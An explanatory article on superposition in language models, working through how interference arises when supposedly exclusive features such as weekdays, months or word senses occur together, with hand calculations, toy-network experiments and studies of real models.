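# Interference when supposedly exclusive features occur together in real text

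## Exclusive concepts and shared directions

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every layer it holds one activation vector per token, a list of a few thousand numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of such networks, try to find out which properties of the text these vectors record, such as whether a token names a month or sits in a passage of French. They call these properties features. Features appear to far outnumber the entries in a vector, so a network has to store some of them in overlapping form, which causes errors when overlapping features occur together. Concepts that exclude one another, like the days of the week, seem the natural ones to overlap, since a word that names Monday does not also name Tuesday. However, ordinary text brings supposedly exclusive concepts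 together in several ways.

### Features as directions

Most work on the subject starts from an additive model of the activation vector. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in small artificial networks, and a recent survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, writes it as

$$h = Wf = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i w_i$$

Here $f$ lists the values of $d$ features, $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $h$ is the activation vector, with $m$ entries. A yes-or-no feature has the value 1 when present and 0 when absent. On the token "Tuesday", $h$ would be the direction for Tuesday plus the directions for any other features present, such as capitalization or the text being a news report.

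At most $m$ directions can stand at right angles to one another in $m$ dimensions. With more features than that, some pairs of directions have a nonzero inner product, which is what "overlap" means here. The overlap shows up when a later layer tries to recover a feature. The simplest readout of feature $i$ takes the inner product of $h$ with $w_i$, and for directions of length 1 the result is

$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j$$

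The sum on the right is interference, the contributions from other active features whose directions overlap with $w_i$. If the direction for Tuesday has an overlap of 0.2 with the direction for another feature, the readout for Tuesday is 0.2 instead of 0 whenever that other feature is present alone.

A small nonlinearity can remove this interference. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained add a constant, the bias, to each readout and then apply a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A bias of −0.2 cancels the stray 0.2. It also lowers the readout for an actual Tuesday to 0.8, but the network can compensate by lengthening the direction. Negative overlaps don't need a bias because the ReLU alone removes the stray reading, which is why small trained networks often arrange directions in opposite pairs, triangles or pentagons.

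Superposition means storing more recoverable features than there are dimensions. Shi and colleagues adopt a two-part test for it from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026): the directions must overlap, and a single decoder must recover every feature to within a stated error. In principle there is plenty of room for this, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. There is also plenty of need for it. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, computes scores for more than 128,000 vocabulary entries from a vector of 4,096 numbers (*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, 2025).

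The experimenter chooses the features in a toy network, but nobody has a list of a language model's features. Researchers usually estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network trained on the language model's activation vectors. One half of the SAE maps an activation vector to a long list of units, called latents, nearly all of which are zero. The other half rebuilds the vector by adding up one learned direction per active latent, scaled by the latent's value. Training needs no labels and favours accurate rebuilding from few active latents. If the additive model holds and training goes well, each latent should correspond to one feature and its direction to that feature's $w_i$.

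Shi and colleagues report that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may split one feature of the network into several latents, and that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values have scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A latent is therefore an estimate of a feature, and errors in either estimate affect a count of how often two latents fire together.

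### Two kinds of interference

How much interference an overlap causes depends on which features are present. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) distinguish two situations in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. Take two yes-or-no features, A and B, whose directions have length 1 and overlap by a small positive amount $c$. Before any bias or ReLU, the readout for A is as follows:

| Features present | Readout for A | Correct value |
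| --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| B only | $c$ | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | $1 + c$ | 1 |

Alternating interference arises when only one of the two features is present. The later layer then has to separate a low reading, $c$, from a high one, 1, which a threshold does well. Simultaneous interference arises when both are present. The later layer then has to respond equally to 1 and $1 + c$ but not at all to $c$, so its response must be flat at the top as well as at the bottom. A ReLU's output keeps rising with its input, and Gurnee and colleagues judge the task much harder for the nonlinearities that language models use. If the overlap is negative, A's reading is too low instead of too high when B is also present.

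The two kinds of interference also differ in how often they occur. Let A and B be independent features, each present on a fraction $p$ of inputs. Alternating interference can occur when exactly one is present, which has probability $2p(1-p)$, or roughly $2p$ for small $p$. Simultaneous interference requires both, which has probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.01$, these are about 2 inputs in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Making the features ten times rarer reduces alternating interference by a factor of about ten and simultaneous interference by a factor of a hundred. The benefit of representing a feature also shrinks in proportion to $p$, about as fast as alternating interference but more slowly than simultaneous interference. Gurnee and colleagues conclude from this that whether superposition is worthwhile depends mostly on simultaneous interference, which fits the earlier finding of Elhage and colleagues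 that rarer features share dimensions more.

Perfectly exclusive features are never present together, so the only interference between them is alternating interference, however common they are. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of two-word phrases such as "social security" and "prime factors", which cannot both end at the same token. Exactly one of all possible word pairs ends at any given position. A network can therefore pack detectors for many such pairs into a few neurons. In the Pythia models (a family of open language models), Gurnee and colleagues found individual early-layer neurons that each respond to many unrelated phrases. Elhage and colleagues built the same property into synthetic data by using sets of features in which at most one is active at a time.

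The argument that exclusive siblings interfere least when packed together has two weaknesses. The first is that rare features seldom occur together even if they are independent. When each feature has a probability $p$ of one in a million, the chance that both occur is $p^2$, which is negligible, so a guarantee that they never occur together reduces interference very little. Exclusivity can reduce interference substantially only among fairly common features.

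The advantage of exclusivity disappears quickly once the features sometimes occur together. Suppose A and B are each active on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and let the violation rate $v$ be the share of A's occurrences on which B is also active. The pair then co-occurs on a fraction $pv$ of inputs. For independent features $v$ equals $p$, so the ratio $v/p$ is the lift, the observed co-occurrence relative to chance. If two sibling features each appear on one token in 1,000 and B is absent from 99% of A's occurrences, their violation rate is 1% and their lift is 10. They are active together, and so interfere, ten times as often as two independent features of the same frequency.

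### What "exclusive" can mean

Whether the guarantee holds depends on which kind of exclusivity is meant. Two days of the week are exclusive in meaning because a date falls on only one of them, and the same is true of months. This is easily confused with a claim about text, that the words for two days or two months seldom appear near each other, or with a claim about the network, that their directions are never active in the same vector. Any one of these claims can be true when another is false.

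The names of different months often occur near each other in text, contrary to the claim that exclusive concepts don't appear together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, counted word pairs within 16 words of each other in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. They found that the rate at which two month names co-occur falls roughly exponentially with the distance between the months in the calendar. Taken at face value, such a curve would mean that month names co-occur more often than chance at every distance. Prieto and colleagues saw the same pattern in longer blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia articles, where January appears with February or December more often than with August. This is unsurprising, since schedules, date ranges and comparisons all put alternatives side by side.

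Text statistics alone do not settle what happens inside a network, because an activation vector belongs to one token at one layer. The days of the week are the best-studied case. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the weekday vectors of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B lie roughly on a circle at many layers, so the seven days seem to take up only about two dimensions. For Mistral, they located the plane of the circle by clustering the features of a sparse autoencoder.

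The circle alone is poor evidence of exclusivity, though. Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia statistics, and the word vectors they computed from the rest still put the months in a circle in the right order. Seasonal words such as "ski" carry enough information to produce the circle, so it would look much the same whether the months appeared together often or never.

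More direct evidence comes from Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, who worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, and it shows how far the answer depends on the unit:

- On one token, exclusivity of the names holds almost by construction. Each weekday name is a single token in this model, and in web text a simple classifier identifies the day nearly perfectly from the vector at that token.
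- In one sentence, two days can easily appear ("open Monday to Friday"), but the network may not carry both forward. At the tokens after a weekday, the classifier drops to near chance, and the circle shrinks to about a tenth of its size.
- In one passage, several days are commoner still, and the text-level count says even less about any single vector.

Gupta and colleagues also tested sentences that name two days on purpose, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and examined the vector at the final full stop. If the network simply added the two directions at equal strength, the vector would point midway between the two days. For days two or three apart it mostly did not. The vectors formed two clusters, one along each day's direction, and as the sentence became more evenly balanced they moved inwards, until at an even split they lay 21–27% closer to the centre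 than in sentences that committed to one day. So a sentence can contain two siblings while the plane that encodes them shows one, weakened. (Neighbouring days lie too close together on the circle for the clusters to separate cleanly.)

This is encouraging for exclusivity inside the network, but it covers a narrow case. The sentences describe one flight with two candidate days, not two people with a flight each, and the network might store a second day outside the plane that the authors examined. Their test on natural text also leaves open whether Monday's direction is sometimes still active on the token "Tuesday". To isolate the effect of the final weekday, they swapped all seven days into the same context and subtracted the average. This would remove most traces of a day mentioned earlier, since such a trace would be much the same in all seven versions.

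The token is also the wrong unit for some features. Gurnee and colleagues give Python code and romance novels as examples of mutually exclusive contexts, and features for such contexts stay active over most tokens of a passage. A single document that mixes two of these contexts can produce a long run of violations, whereas a pair of weekday names might produce one or none.

### How exclusivity breaks

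Real text breaks exclusivity in three main ways, each of which one sentence can illustrate:

- An ambiguous token: "He waited by the bank until it opened." A model that reads from left to right reaches "bank" before the words that settle its sense, so both the riverside and the financial reading may be active on that token.
- A mixed category: "The flag is red and yellow." Colours look like alternatives, yet one object can have two of them.
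- Several entities: "Alice flies on Monday and Bob flies on Tuesday." Each flight has one day, but a vector late in the sentence may need to record both, together with who flies when.

When exclusivity breaks down, the network can sometimes correct the resulting distortion before it does harm. "May" is both a month and a verb, and Karkada and colleagues found that when every occurrence of the word shares one fixed vector, the verb sense distorts the word's position among the months. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, this distortion disappears as the vector passes through the layers if the prompt makes the month sense clear.

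Two questions follow. The first is how wrong the readouts become, for a given arrangement of directions, when two siblings are active together. The second is how many dimensions exclusivity still saves a network when siblings are active together as often as they are in real activations.

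## The cost of one co-occurrence, calculated

The harm one co-occurrence does depends on the angles between the siblings' directions, and for small groups it can be calculated in a few lines. The examples here are the opposite pair, the triangle (three directions in a plane, 120° apart) and the pentagon (five, 72° apart), all of which Elhage and colleagues found in their small networks. Every direction has length 1, and every feature is either absent (0) or present at full strength (1). The readout is the inner product followed by a ReLU, with no bias for now. Researchers call it "tied" because the same direction both stores and reads the feature.

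### Three arrangements worked by hand

Let A's direction be +1 and B's be −1 on a single axis, so that $h = f_A - f_B$. A alone gives $h = 1$, and the readouts are 1 for A and ReLU(−1) = 0 for B. B alone gives $h = -1$, and the readouts are 0 for A and 1 for B. Both cases are free of error, so one dimension is enough to represent two features that never co-occur. When both are active, $h = 1 - 1 = 0$ and both readouts are 0, the same as for an input with neither feature.

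In the triangle, any two directions have an inner product of −½, and the three directions sum to zero. When only A is active, its readout is 1, while B and C get −½, which the ReLU turns into 0. If A and B are both active, then $h = w_A + w_B = -w_C$. The readouts for A and B are each 1 − ½ = ½, and C gets −1, which becomes 0. So the right two features have nonzero readouts, but at half their strength. If all three are active, $h = 0$ and every readout is 0.

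The pentagon is less tidy. Neighbouring directions have an inner product of cos 72° ≈ 0.309, so even a single active feature makes its two neighbours read 0.309 instead of 0. Directions that are not neighbours have an inner product of cos 144° ≈ −0.809. Suppose A and C are active and B, which lies between them, is absent. Then

$$w_A + w_C = 2\cos 72^\circ \; w_B \approx 0.618\, w_B$$

The activation points exactly along B. The readout for B is 0.618, while the readouts for A and C, the features present, are each 1 − 0.809 = 0.191. Two neighbours active together distort the readouts far less, giving 1.309 for each neighbour and 0 for the other three features.

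The table lists these results. Squared error is the squared difference between readout and correct value, summed over all features in the group. An "ordinary input" has at most one sibling active at any strength.

| Arrangement | Active | Active features read | Absent features read | Squared error | Ordinary input with the same activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposite pair | both | 0 and 0 | – | 2 | the empty input |
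| Triangle | two | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |
| Triangle | all three | 0, 0 and 0 | – | 3 | the empty input |
| Pentagon | two neighbours | 1.309 and 1.309 | 0 | 0.19 | none |
| Pentagon | two non-neighbours | 0.191 and 0.191 | 0.618 for one, 0 for the rest | 1.69 | the absent sibling at 0.618 |

Unlike this one, the pentagons that Elhage and colleagues trained have a slight negative bias and longer directions, which reduce the false readings from single features. This lowers the error on ordinary inputs but raises it on co-occurrences. A bias of −0.447, with directions lengthened until a single active feature reads 1 again, would remove the neighbours' false 0.309 completely. With A and C active, however, both would read 0 and the absent B would read 0.447. The squared error would rise to 2.2, which is higher than if every feature read 0. A smaller bias has an intermediate effect, but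 A and C still both read 0 once the bias is more negative than about −0.24.

Training does not prevent this interference because inputs with two active features are rare. Elhage and colleagues split the average training error into a term for inputs with no active feature, a term for inputs with one, and so on. For sparse features, the terms for none and one dominate. Their pentagons came from training on five independent features, each present on 5% of inputs, so exactly one feature was active on about 20% of inputs and exactly two on about 2%. For a perfectly exclusive group, the two-feature term has a weight of zero, so training puts no limit on the error for pairs. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, treat exclusivity, rather than sparsity, as the basic condition for sharing dimensions, and warn that features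 active together in a shared space may cancel.

### Hidden errors

An error is hidden when an ordinary input could have produced the same activation. The opposite pair, the full triangle and the non-neighbouring pair in the pentagon all give hidden errors. A later layer that receives $h = 0$ cannot detect that two siblings were present, and one that receives 0.618 of B's direction cannot distinguish the pair from a weak B.

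The triangle with two active features is different, since no single feature at any positive strength produces $-w_C$. A better decoder can therefore correct the half-strength readings. One takes the three inner products before the ReLU, subtracts the smallest from all three and multiplies by ⅔. For A and B active, the products are ½, ½ and −1. Subtracting −1 gives 1½, 1½ and 0, and multiplying gives the correct strengths of 1, 1 and 0. This works at any strengths, provided at least one of the three features is absent. This condition is needed because adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves $h$ unchanged. For example, A and B at strength 2 with C at strength 1 give the same vector as A and B alone at strength 1, and the decoder returns the sparser of the two.

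No decoder can recover the features when both members of the opposite pair, or all three members of the triangle, are active. Shi and colleagues note that the triangle produces the same vector when all its features are active as when none are, so the information is lost before decoding begins.

In the pentagon, assuming sparsity makes matters worse, because the sparsest explanation of 0.618 along B is that B alone is weakly active, which is false. A decoder could do better only if it knew that every strength is exactly 0 or 1, because then no ordinary input has length 0.618. That assumption is fragile, since strengths in most toy networks vary continuously and features outside the group add their own interference.

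The same error could affect the weekdays from the previous section. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle and the network simply added their directions, Monday plus Wednesday would equal about 1.25 times Tuesday. The two-day sentences that Gupta and colleagues tested mostly did not produce such midpoints, which suggests that Llama does something other than simply add the directions.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) takes from compressed sensing a general condition for when a decoder can succeed. If at most $k$ features are active on any input, the difference between two lists of feature values has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. All such lists therefore give different activations if the matrix $W$ sends no nonzero vector with $2k$ or fewer nonzero entries to zero. Randomly spread directions in enough dimensions meet this condition with high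 probability, so a pair of unrelated features that co-occur is recoverable in principle. The tight packing that exclusivity makes attractive can break the condition, which makes co-occurrences hard to recover. An opposite pair violates it even at $k = 1$, because $W$ sends the list (1, 1) to zero. The triangle violates it at $k = 2$ through the list (1, 1, 1), and its pairs are recoverable only because the strengths cannot be negative.

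Even when the condition holds, recovery takes more than a single pass. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders, whose encoders are fixed maps, with a procedure that searches for a sparse explanation of each activation. They tested both on combinations of features that had never occurred together in training. Given the true directions, the search recovered the active features almost perfectly at every size tested. The autoencoders did badly because their encoders had adapted to the combinations in the training data. The search also fell short when it used the directions the autoencoders had learned, because many of those were wrong. A language model's next layer is also a fixed map shaped by the combinations in its training text, so it may not recover features as well as an ideal decoder could.

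### The average cost

The damage on a single input says little about whether sharing is worthwhile, since that depends on how often such inputs occur. A common measure of average quality, which Prieto and colleagues define for each feature, is

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i - \hat f_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}[f_i]}$$

where $\hat f_i$ is the readout. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and a readout that always returned the feature's average would score 0.

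Shi and colleagues calculate this score for the opposite pair, using two independent yes-or-no features, each present with probability $p$. The ReLU readout is wrong only when both are present, which happens with probability $p^2$, and each feature's squared error is then 1. Each feature's variance is $p(1-p)$, so $R^2 = 1 - p/(1-p)$, which approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

Siblings are not independent, but only one term has to change. Let $q$ be the probability that both are present, whatever it is. With the violation rate $v = q/p$, the score of each feature becomes

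$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{q}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{v}{1-p}$$

For rare features this is close to $1 - v$. The same single dimension could instead store one feature perfectly and drop the other, always reading it as 0. That gives an average squared error of $p$, against $2q$ for sharing, because a co-occurrence makes both readouts wrong. Sharing therefore has the lower error when $2q < p$, which means when $v$ is below ½.

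This threshold somewhat overstates how much co-occurrence sharing can tolerate. Shi and colleagues point out that a decoder could output the dropped feature's average instead of 0, which barely matters when $p$ is small. A decoder could also predict the dropped feature from the stored one, which works well when the violation rate is high. For rare features, this reduces the loss from dropping one to about $p(1 - v^2)$ and lowers the break-even point to $v \approx 0.41$. With either threshold, siblings have to co-occur in a large share of their appearances before dropping one entirely works better than sharing.

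The picture is less comfortable when the comparison is with unrelated features. Take siblings that are each present on 1% of tokens:

| Violation rate $v$ | Co-occurrences per million tokens | Lift | $R^2$ of each feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (perfect exclusivity) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1% (independence) | 100 | 1 | 0.990 |
| 5% | 500 | 5 | 0.949 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 20 | 0.798 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 0.495 |

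In the 5% row, the siblings look nearly exclusive but still co-occur more often than chance, so two unrelated features of the same frequency would have made a better pair. Perfect exclusivity would have raised $R^2$ by only 0.01 over independence, while a violation rate of 5% lowers it by 0.04. For more common features, with $p = 0.1$, the same violation rate corresponds to a lift of 0.5, and $R^2$ is 0.94 compared with 0.89 for independent features, so imperfect exclusivity still helps.

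An average also doesn't show where the errors fall. With $p = 0.01$ and $v = 5\%$, the readout for A is correct on 99.95% of all tokens and finds 95% of A's occurrences, but it finds none of those where A and B co-occur. By construction, these are the ambiguous words, mixed categories and multi-entity sentences rather than a random sample of the text, so a model that needs both siblings to handle such text would fail there consistently.

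The two siblings can lose different amounts. Suppose that A is present on 1% of tokens, B on 0.1%, and both on 0.05%. A then loses 5% of its occurrences and keeps an $R^2$ of 0.95, while B loses half and drops to 0.50. A similar imbalance is likely between a word's dominant sense and a rare one. The break-even point depends on the rarer feature, because the network would drop that one, and in this example sharing has only just stopped being worthwhile.

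Almost all of this depends on a nonlinear readout. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout of an independent opposite pair has an $R^2$ of exactly ½, however rare the features are, because it cannot remove the errors that arise when only one is present. Extending their calculation to dependent features gives an $R^2$ of $(1-v)/(2(1-p))$. At $p = 0.01$ this is 0.505 under perfect exclusivity and 0.48 at a violation rate of 5%, so neither exclusivity nor its violation changes the performance of a linear readout much.

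These formulas are for the opposite pair, which is a harsh case. In the triangle, a co-occurrence of two features gives each a squared error of only ¼, so if one sibling accompanies A in 5% of A's occurrences, $R^2$ is 0.987 instead of 0.949. Siblings that form a visible circle may also use more than two dimensions. In a small network that Prieto and colleagues trained on the words of Wikipedia passages, the month names form a circle, but a linear decoder recovers them with an $R^2$ of 0.98, so the circle must be only the most prominent part of an arrangement that uses more dimensions.

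### Unequal strengths

Two siblings will rarely be active at exactly the same strength. When their strengths differ, the readout for the opposite pair returns the difference for the stronger feature and 0 for the weaker one, so both are wrong by the strength of the weaker. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives an example in which A at 0.6 with B at 0.3 produces the same activation as A alone at 0.3, so no readout can be right for both inputs. The error is smaller than when both features are at full strength, but it is still hidden, because the activation matches that of a weak A instead of an empty input.

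If the strengths are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the loss in $R^2$ is about half of what the yes-or-no formula gives, and a violation rate of 5% at $p = 0.01$ leaves $R^2$ at about 0.975. In the triangle, A's readout falls to 0 once B is more than twice as strong as A, although the decoder that subtracts the smallest product still recovers both.

Samanta and colleagues measured the effect in 100 small networks that squeeze 16 features into four dimensions, with A and B forced into opposite directions and feature strengths between 0.2 and 1. They were testing whether restoring a single bias would let a network trained to stop reporting B report it again. When only one of the two features was present, the restored readout distinguished B from A with a score of 0.946, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When both were present, its mean squared error for B was 0.375, hardly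 better than the error of about 0.41 from always outputting zero at these strengths. Part of that error may come from the earlier training to suppress B, but a test on single features would have missed it.

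## Small networks trained on exclusive and correlated features

The calculations above took the arrangement of directions as given. In a real network, training produces the arrangement, and the result depends on which features tend to occur together. Small networks are useful for studying this because the experimenter generates the data and so knows every feature and every co-occurrence rate. Most of these networks use the tied readout with a bias $b$, which rebuilds the list of feature values $f$ as $\text{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b)$. Training reduces the squared difference between $f$ and the rebuilt list.

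### Opposite, orthogonal or side by side

Elhage and colleagues tried this design on two extreme kinds of feature set. In a correlated set, the features are always present or absent together, but their strengths vary independently. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is present at a time. The violation rate between siblings is therefore 100% in a correlated set and zero in an anticorrelated one.

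With two sets of two features in two dimensions, the trained directions form a cross whether the two features in each set, called partners here, are anticorrelated or correlated. Anticorrelated partners share an axis and point in opposite directions. Correlated partners are at right angles, so each shares its axis with a feature from the other set. The arrangements differ because opposite directions fail only when both features are present, and correlated partners always occur together while anticorrelated partners never do.

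When three correlated pairs shared two dimensions, training placed the six directions in a hexagon with partners next to each other, so that each partner raised the other's readout. As the features became more common, partners began to merge, and a merged pair keeps only the sum of its two features. No pair merged while the features were present in fewer than about 5% of inputs, one pair merged between 5% and 15%, and all three had merged by 25%. Above about 50%, the result matched principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to compress correlated data with a linear map.

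Correlated features end up at right angles if there is room, side by side if there isn't, and merged if there is even less room. Anticorrelated features end up pointing in opposite directions. In a larger network with two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were also nearly orthogonal, and almost all the overlap was between the sets.

### Exclusive groups get their own subspaces

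Huang and Hahn extended the anticorrelated case to 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features form two independent groups of 20 mutually exclusive features. Each group is inactive on a quarter of inputs and has exactly one active feature, with a strength between 0 and 1, on the rest. Each feature is thus active on 3.75% of inputs, and 56% of inputs have two active features, one from each group.

After training, features in the same group overlapped and features in different groups were at right angles. Each group had its own subspace of about five dimensions, or four features per dimension. The rebuilt lists left 5.9% of the variance in the feature values unexplained. (Five dimensions per group would leave two of the 12 unused. When Huang and Hahn later split the space automatically, without using the known features, they got two subspaces of six.)

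That error must be mostly alternating interference, because siblings were never active together in the data and the other group, whose directions are orthogonal, can contribute little. In five dimensions, at most ten directions can avoid positive overlaps with one another, by forming five opposite pairs. With 20 directions, some features must therefore cause false positive readings in their siblings even when active alone, and a bias that removes those readings also erases weak activations. Dense packing therefore causes error even when features are perfectly exclusive.

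Huang and Hahn also varied how often the groups are silent:

| Share of inputs on which a group is silent | Share with both groups active | Variance unexplained | Overlap between groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 0.028 | little or none |
| 25% | 56% | 0.059 | none |
| 50% | 25% | 0.028 | little or none |
| 75% | 6% | 0.035 | weak |

Rarer groups are active together less often, and at 75% silence their subspaces begin to overlap. This fits the idea that training separates features according to how often they co-occur. Little co-occurrence between individual features is enough to separate them. At 50% silence, when a feature is active, each feature in the other group is active only 2.5% of the time, but there are 20 such features, and together they are active half the time. For a large group, the sum of the violation rates matters, and it can be high even when each rate is low.

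The errors don't follow a clear trend, because the 25% case is worse than its neighbours on both sides. Huang and Hahn do not explain this. They say they trained the other three networks until convergence, so the 25% network may have stopped at a poorer solution.

A second set of variants split the 40 features into four groups, of 5, 15, 5 and 15, and each group had no active features on 25% of inputs. The unexplained variance was 0.166 in 10 dimensions, 0.066 in 12 and 0.016 in 16. With 16 dimensions, features had enough room to become orthogonal even within groups. Ten dimensions were too few for four separate subspaces, and the two groups of 15 had to share one. Their features are rarer, each present on 5% of inputs against 15% in the groups of five, so sharing does less harm there than it would elsewhere. But both groups are active on 56% of inputs, so this is the closest these experiments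 come to a shared subspace whose features often occur together. The unexplained variance was two and a half times as high as with 12 dimensions, although losing two dimensions would have caused some of the increase anyway.

The basic pattern also appeared in larger networks. One with 64 dimensions had 400 features, split into four groups of 40 to 160 features each. The groups were again clearly orthogonal, and the unexplained variance was 0.033.

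### Exclusivity against sparsity

These networks illustrate Huang and Hahn's view that exclusivity may be a more basic condition for sharing dimensions than sparsity. The damage from sharing depends on whether the particular features that share dimensions are active at the same time, and sparsity doesn't distinguish between features. Huang and Hahn expect exclusive groups to be very common in language models, because many quantities that a model has to track take one value at a time. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and another token, and two digits can't sum to both 5 and 6. Their third example, that a sentence whose subject is Alice doesn't have Bob as its subject, is weaker, because the subject can be "Alice and Bob".

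The experiments don't separate the effect of exclusivity from that of sparsity. Even when every input activates a feature in each group, each of the 40 features is present on only 5% of inputs, which is sparse enough for the independent features of Elhage and colleagues to form a pentagon. A fair test would compare the exclusive groups with 40 independent features of the same frequency, but Huang and Hahn don't report one. The difference could be considerable, because in a group of 20 independent features, each present on 3.75% of inputs, two or more would be active on about 17% of inputs.

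For common features, though, the argument is clearly right. Suppose two features are each present on half of all inputs. An opposite pair stores both perfectly in one dimension if they never occur together, but the formula gives it an $R^2$ of zero if they are independent. Neither feature is sparse in either case, so the difference comes from exclusivity alone. Among rare features, exclusivity matters mainly when many siblings share one small subspace.

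### Words that share a passage

The rule for a synthetic group of features always holds. Prieto and colleagues instead took their features from text. They cut WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each block. Each word is a yes-or-no feature, and the list for a block ignores word order and repetition. They then trained networks of the same kind, with various numbers of dimensions, on about 1.6 million of these lists.

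Because the unit here is a passage rather than a token, the network has to store the months as correlated features. A network of this kind with 1,000 dimensions produced the circle of months mentioned earlier, which a linear decoder can read almost perfectly. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition, because the overlapping directions can be read without a ReLU to filter out the interference.

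Linear superposition works because interference can help. Suppose features A and B always occur together, and a network represents both with the same vector of length $1/\sqrt{2}$. When they are present, A's readout receives ½ from A and ½ from B, giving the correct value of 1. More generally, a feature whose vector has length $\|w_i\|$ contributes only $\|w_i\|^2 f_i$ to its own readout. If the correlations in the data are strong enough to fit into the available dimensions, the best linear network gets exactly the missing part, $(1-\|w_i\|^2) f_i$, from the other active features. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. The correlations in real text fit only approximately, so some harmful interference remains for the ReLU and the bias to remove.

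For example, if "Christmas" is the only word in the input, its readout is about 0.2 instead of 1. The direction for "December" overlaps positively with the direction for "Christmas", so the readout rises towards 1 when both words are present. If a block lists every month, the contributions from months all round the circle nearly cancel. This kind of cancellation destroyed information in the triangle, but here it prevents a false "Christmas".

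The words associated with the Beatles depend on context even more. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band members are too rare to get nearly independent dimensions. When such a word is the only one in the input, the network barely recovers it, but on ordinary held-out text the $R^2$ for these words is above 0.5. In 81% of the held-out samples that contain "Beatles", the readout is closer to 1 than when the word stands alone. The $R^2$ is better evidence than this percentage that context supplies information the word's own direction lacks, because the readout for the word alone is so poor that it is easy to improve on.

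Networks trained on correlated features don't always use constructive interference. Prieto and colleagues also trained networks on 12 synthetic months in which neighbouring months tend to occur together. With fewer than six dimensions, the months' directions formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs, and with 12, each month had its own dimension. At the paper's default generator settings, a given month occurs with a particular neighbouring month roughly 70% of the time, and with the month half a year away less than 2% of the time. Giving months half a year apart opposite directions would therefore rarely cause an error. When there are enough dimensions for each such pair to have its own axis, filtering out interference is more accurate than relying on it.

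The balance also depends on weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, which favours shared structure. A network that filters interference needs a direction of length about 1 for every feature, so the total squared length of its directions is roughly the number of features. A network that relies on shared structure needs a total of only about the number of dimensions. In the word networks, clusters of related words faded as the width grew from 200 to 800 dimensions and reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

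A single network can use both linear and nonlinear encoding. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words with an $R^2$ of at least 0.5, and another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder. The remaining words, more than half of the vocabulary, presumably did not reach that threshold with either decoder.

### Whether co-occurrence is a cost

Co-occurrence therefore increases error under some arrangements and reduces it under others, as a pair of siblings in one dimension shows. As calculated earlier, opposite directions have an average error of $2pv$, where $p$ is the frequency of each sibling and $v$ is the violation rate. If the siblings instead point the same way with length $1/\sqrt{2}$, co-occurrences cause no error. But when only one is present, both readouts are ½, which is too low for the present sibling and too high for the absent one.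 The error is ½ on each such input, and the average is $p(1-v)$.

| Violation rate $v$ | Error with opposite directions | Error with the same direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | $p$ |
| 5% | $0.10p$ | $0.95p$ |
| 20% | $0.40p$ | $0.80p$ |
| 33% | $0.67p$ | $0.67p$ |
| 50% | $p$ | $0.50p$ |
| 90% | $1.80p$ | $0.10p$ |

The two arrangements perform equally well at a violation rate of one third. That rate is below both thresholds for dropping a sibling, so a network under pressure should start to merge siblings before it drops one. This result also agrees with the side-by-side and merged directions that Elhage and colleagues found at a violation rate of 100%.

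Giving siblings opposite directions causes errors on inputs where they occur together, while giving features a shared direction causes errors on inputs where one occurs without the features that usually accompany it. Prieto and colleagues observed the second kind of error directly, since the bias that prevents a false "Christmas" in a December passage also lowers the readout when "Christmas" appears in an unrelated one.

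Constructive interference helps little when siblings are nearly exclusive. At a violation rate of 5%, opposite directions produce about a tenth of the error of a shared direction, so training should give the siblings opposite directions, even though the representation then fails in the rare cases where both occur. Constructive interference becomes useful only when siblings occur together much of the time, as month names may in a long passage. Other words could still help on a particular input, since a passage about skiing is evidence for winter months, but this depends on both siblings appearing in their usual contexts.

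### Correlations, tasks and the resulting geometry

Co-occurrence rates can determine the whole arrangement. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks to name the class with the most evidence in the input, after compressing the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes. They compared three conditions:

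- With independent evidence, the angles between the classes varied freely from one training run to the next.
- When pairs of classes received evidence together, the partners ended up at right angles and the other angles remained free.
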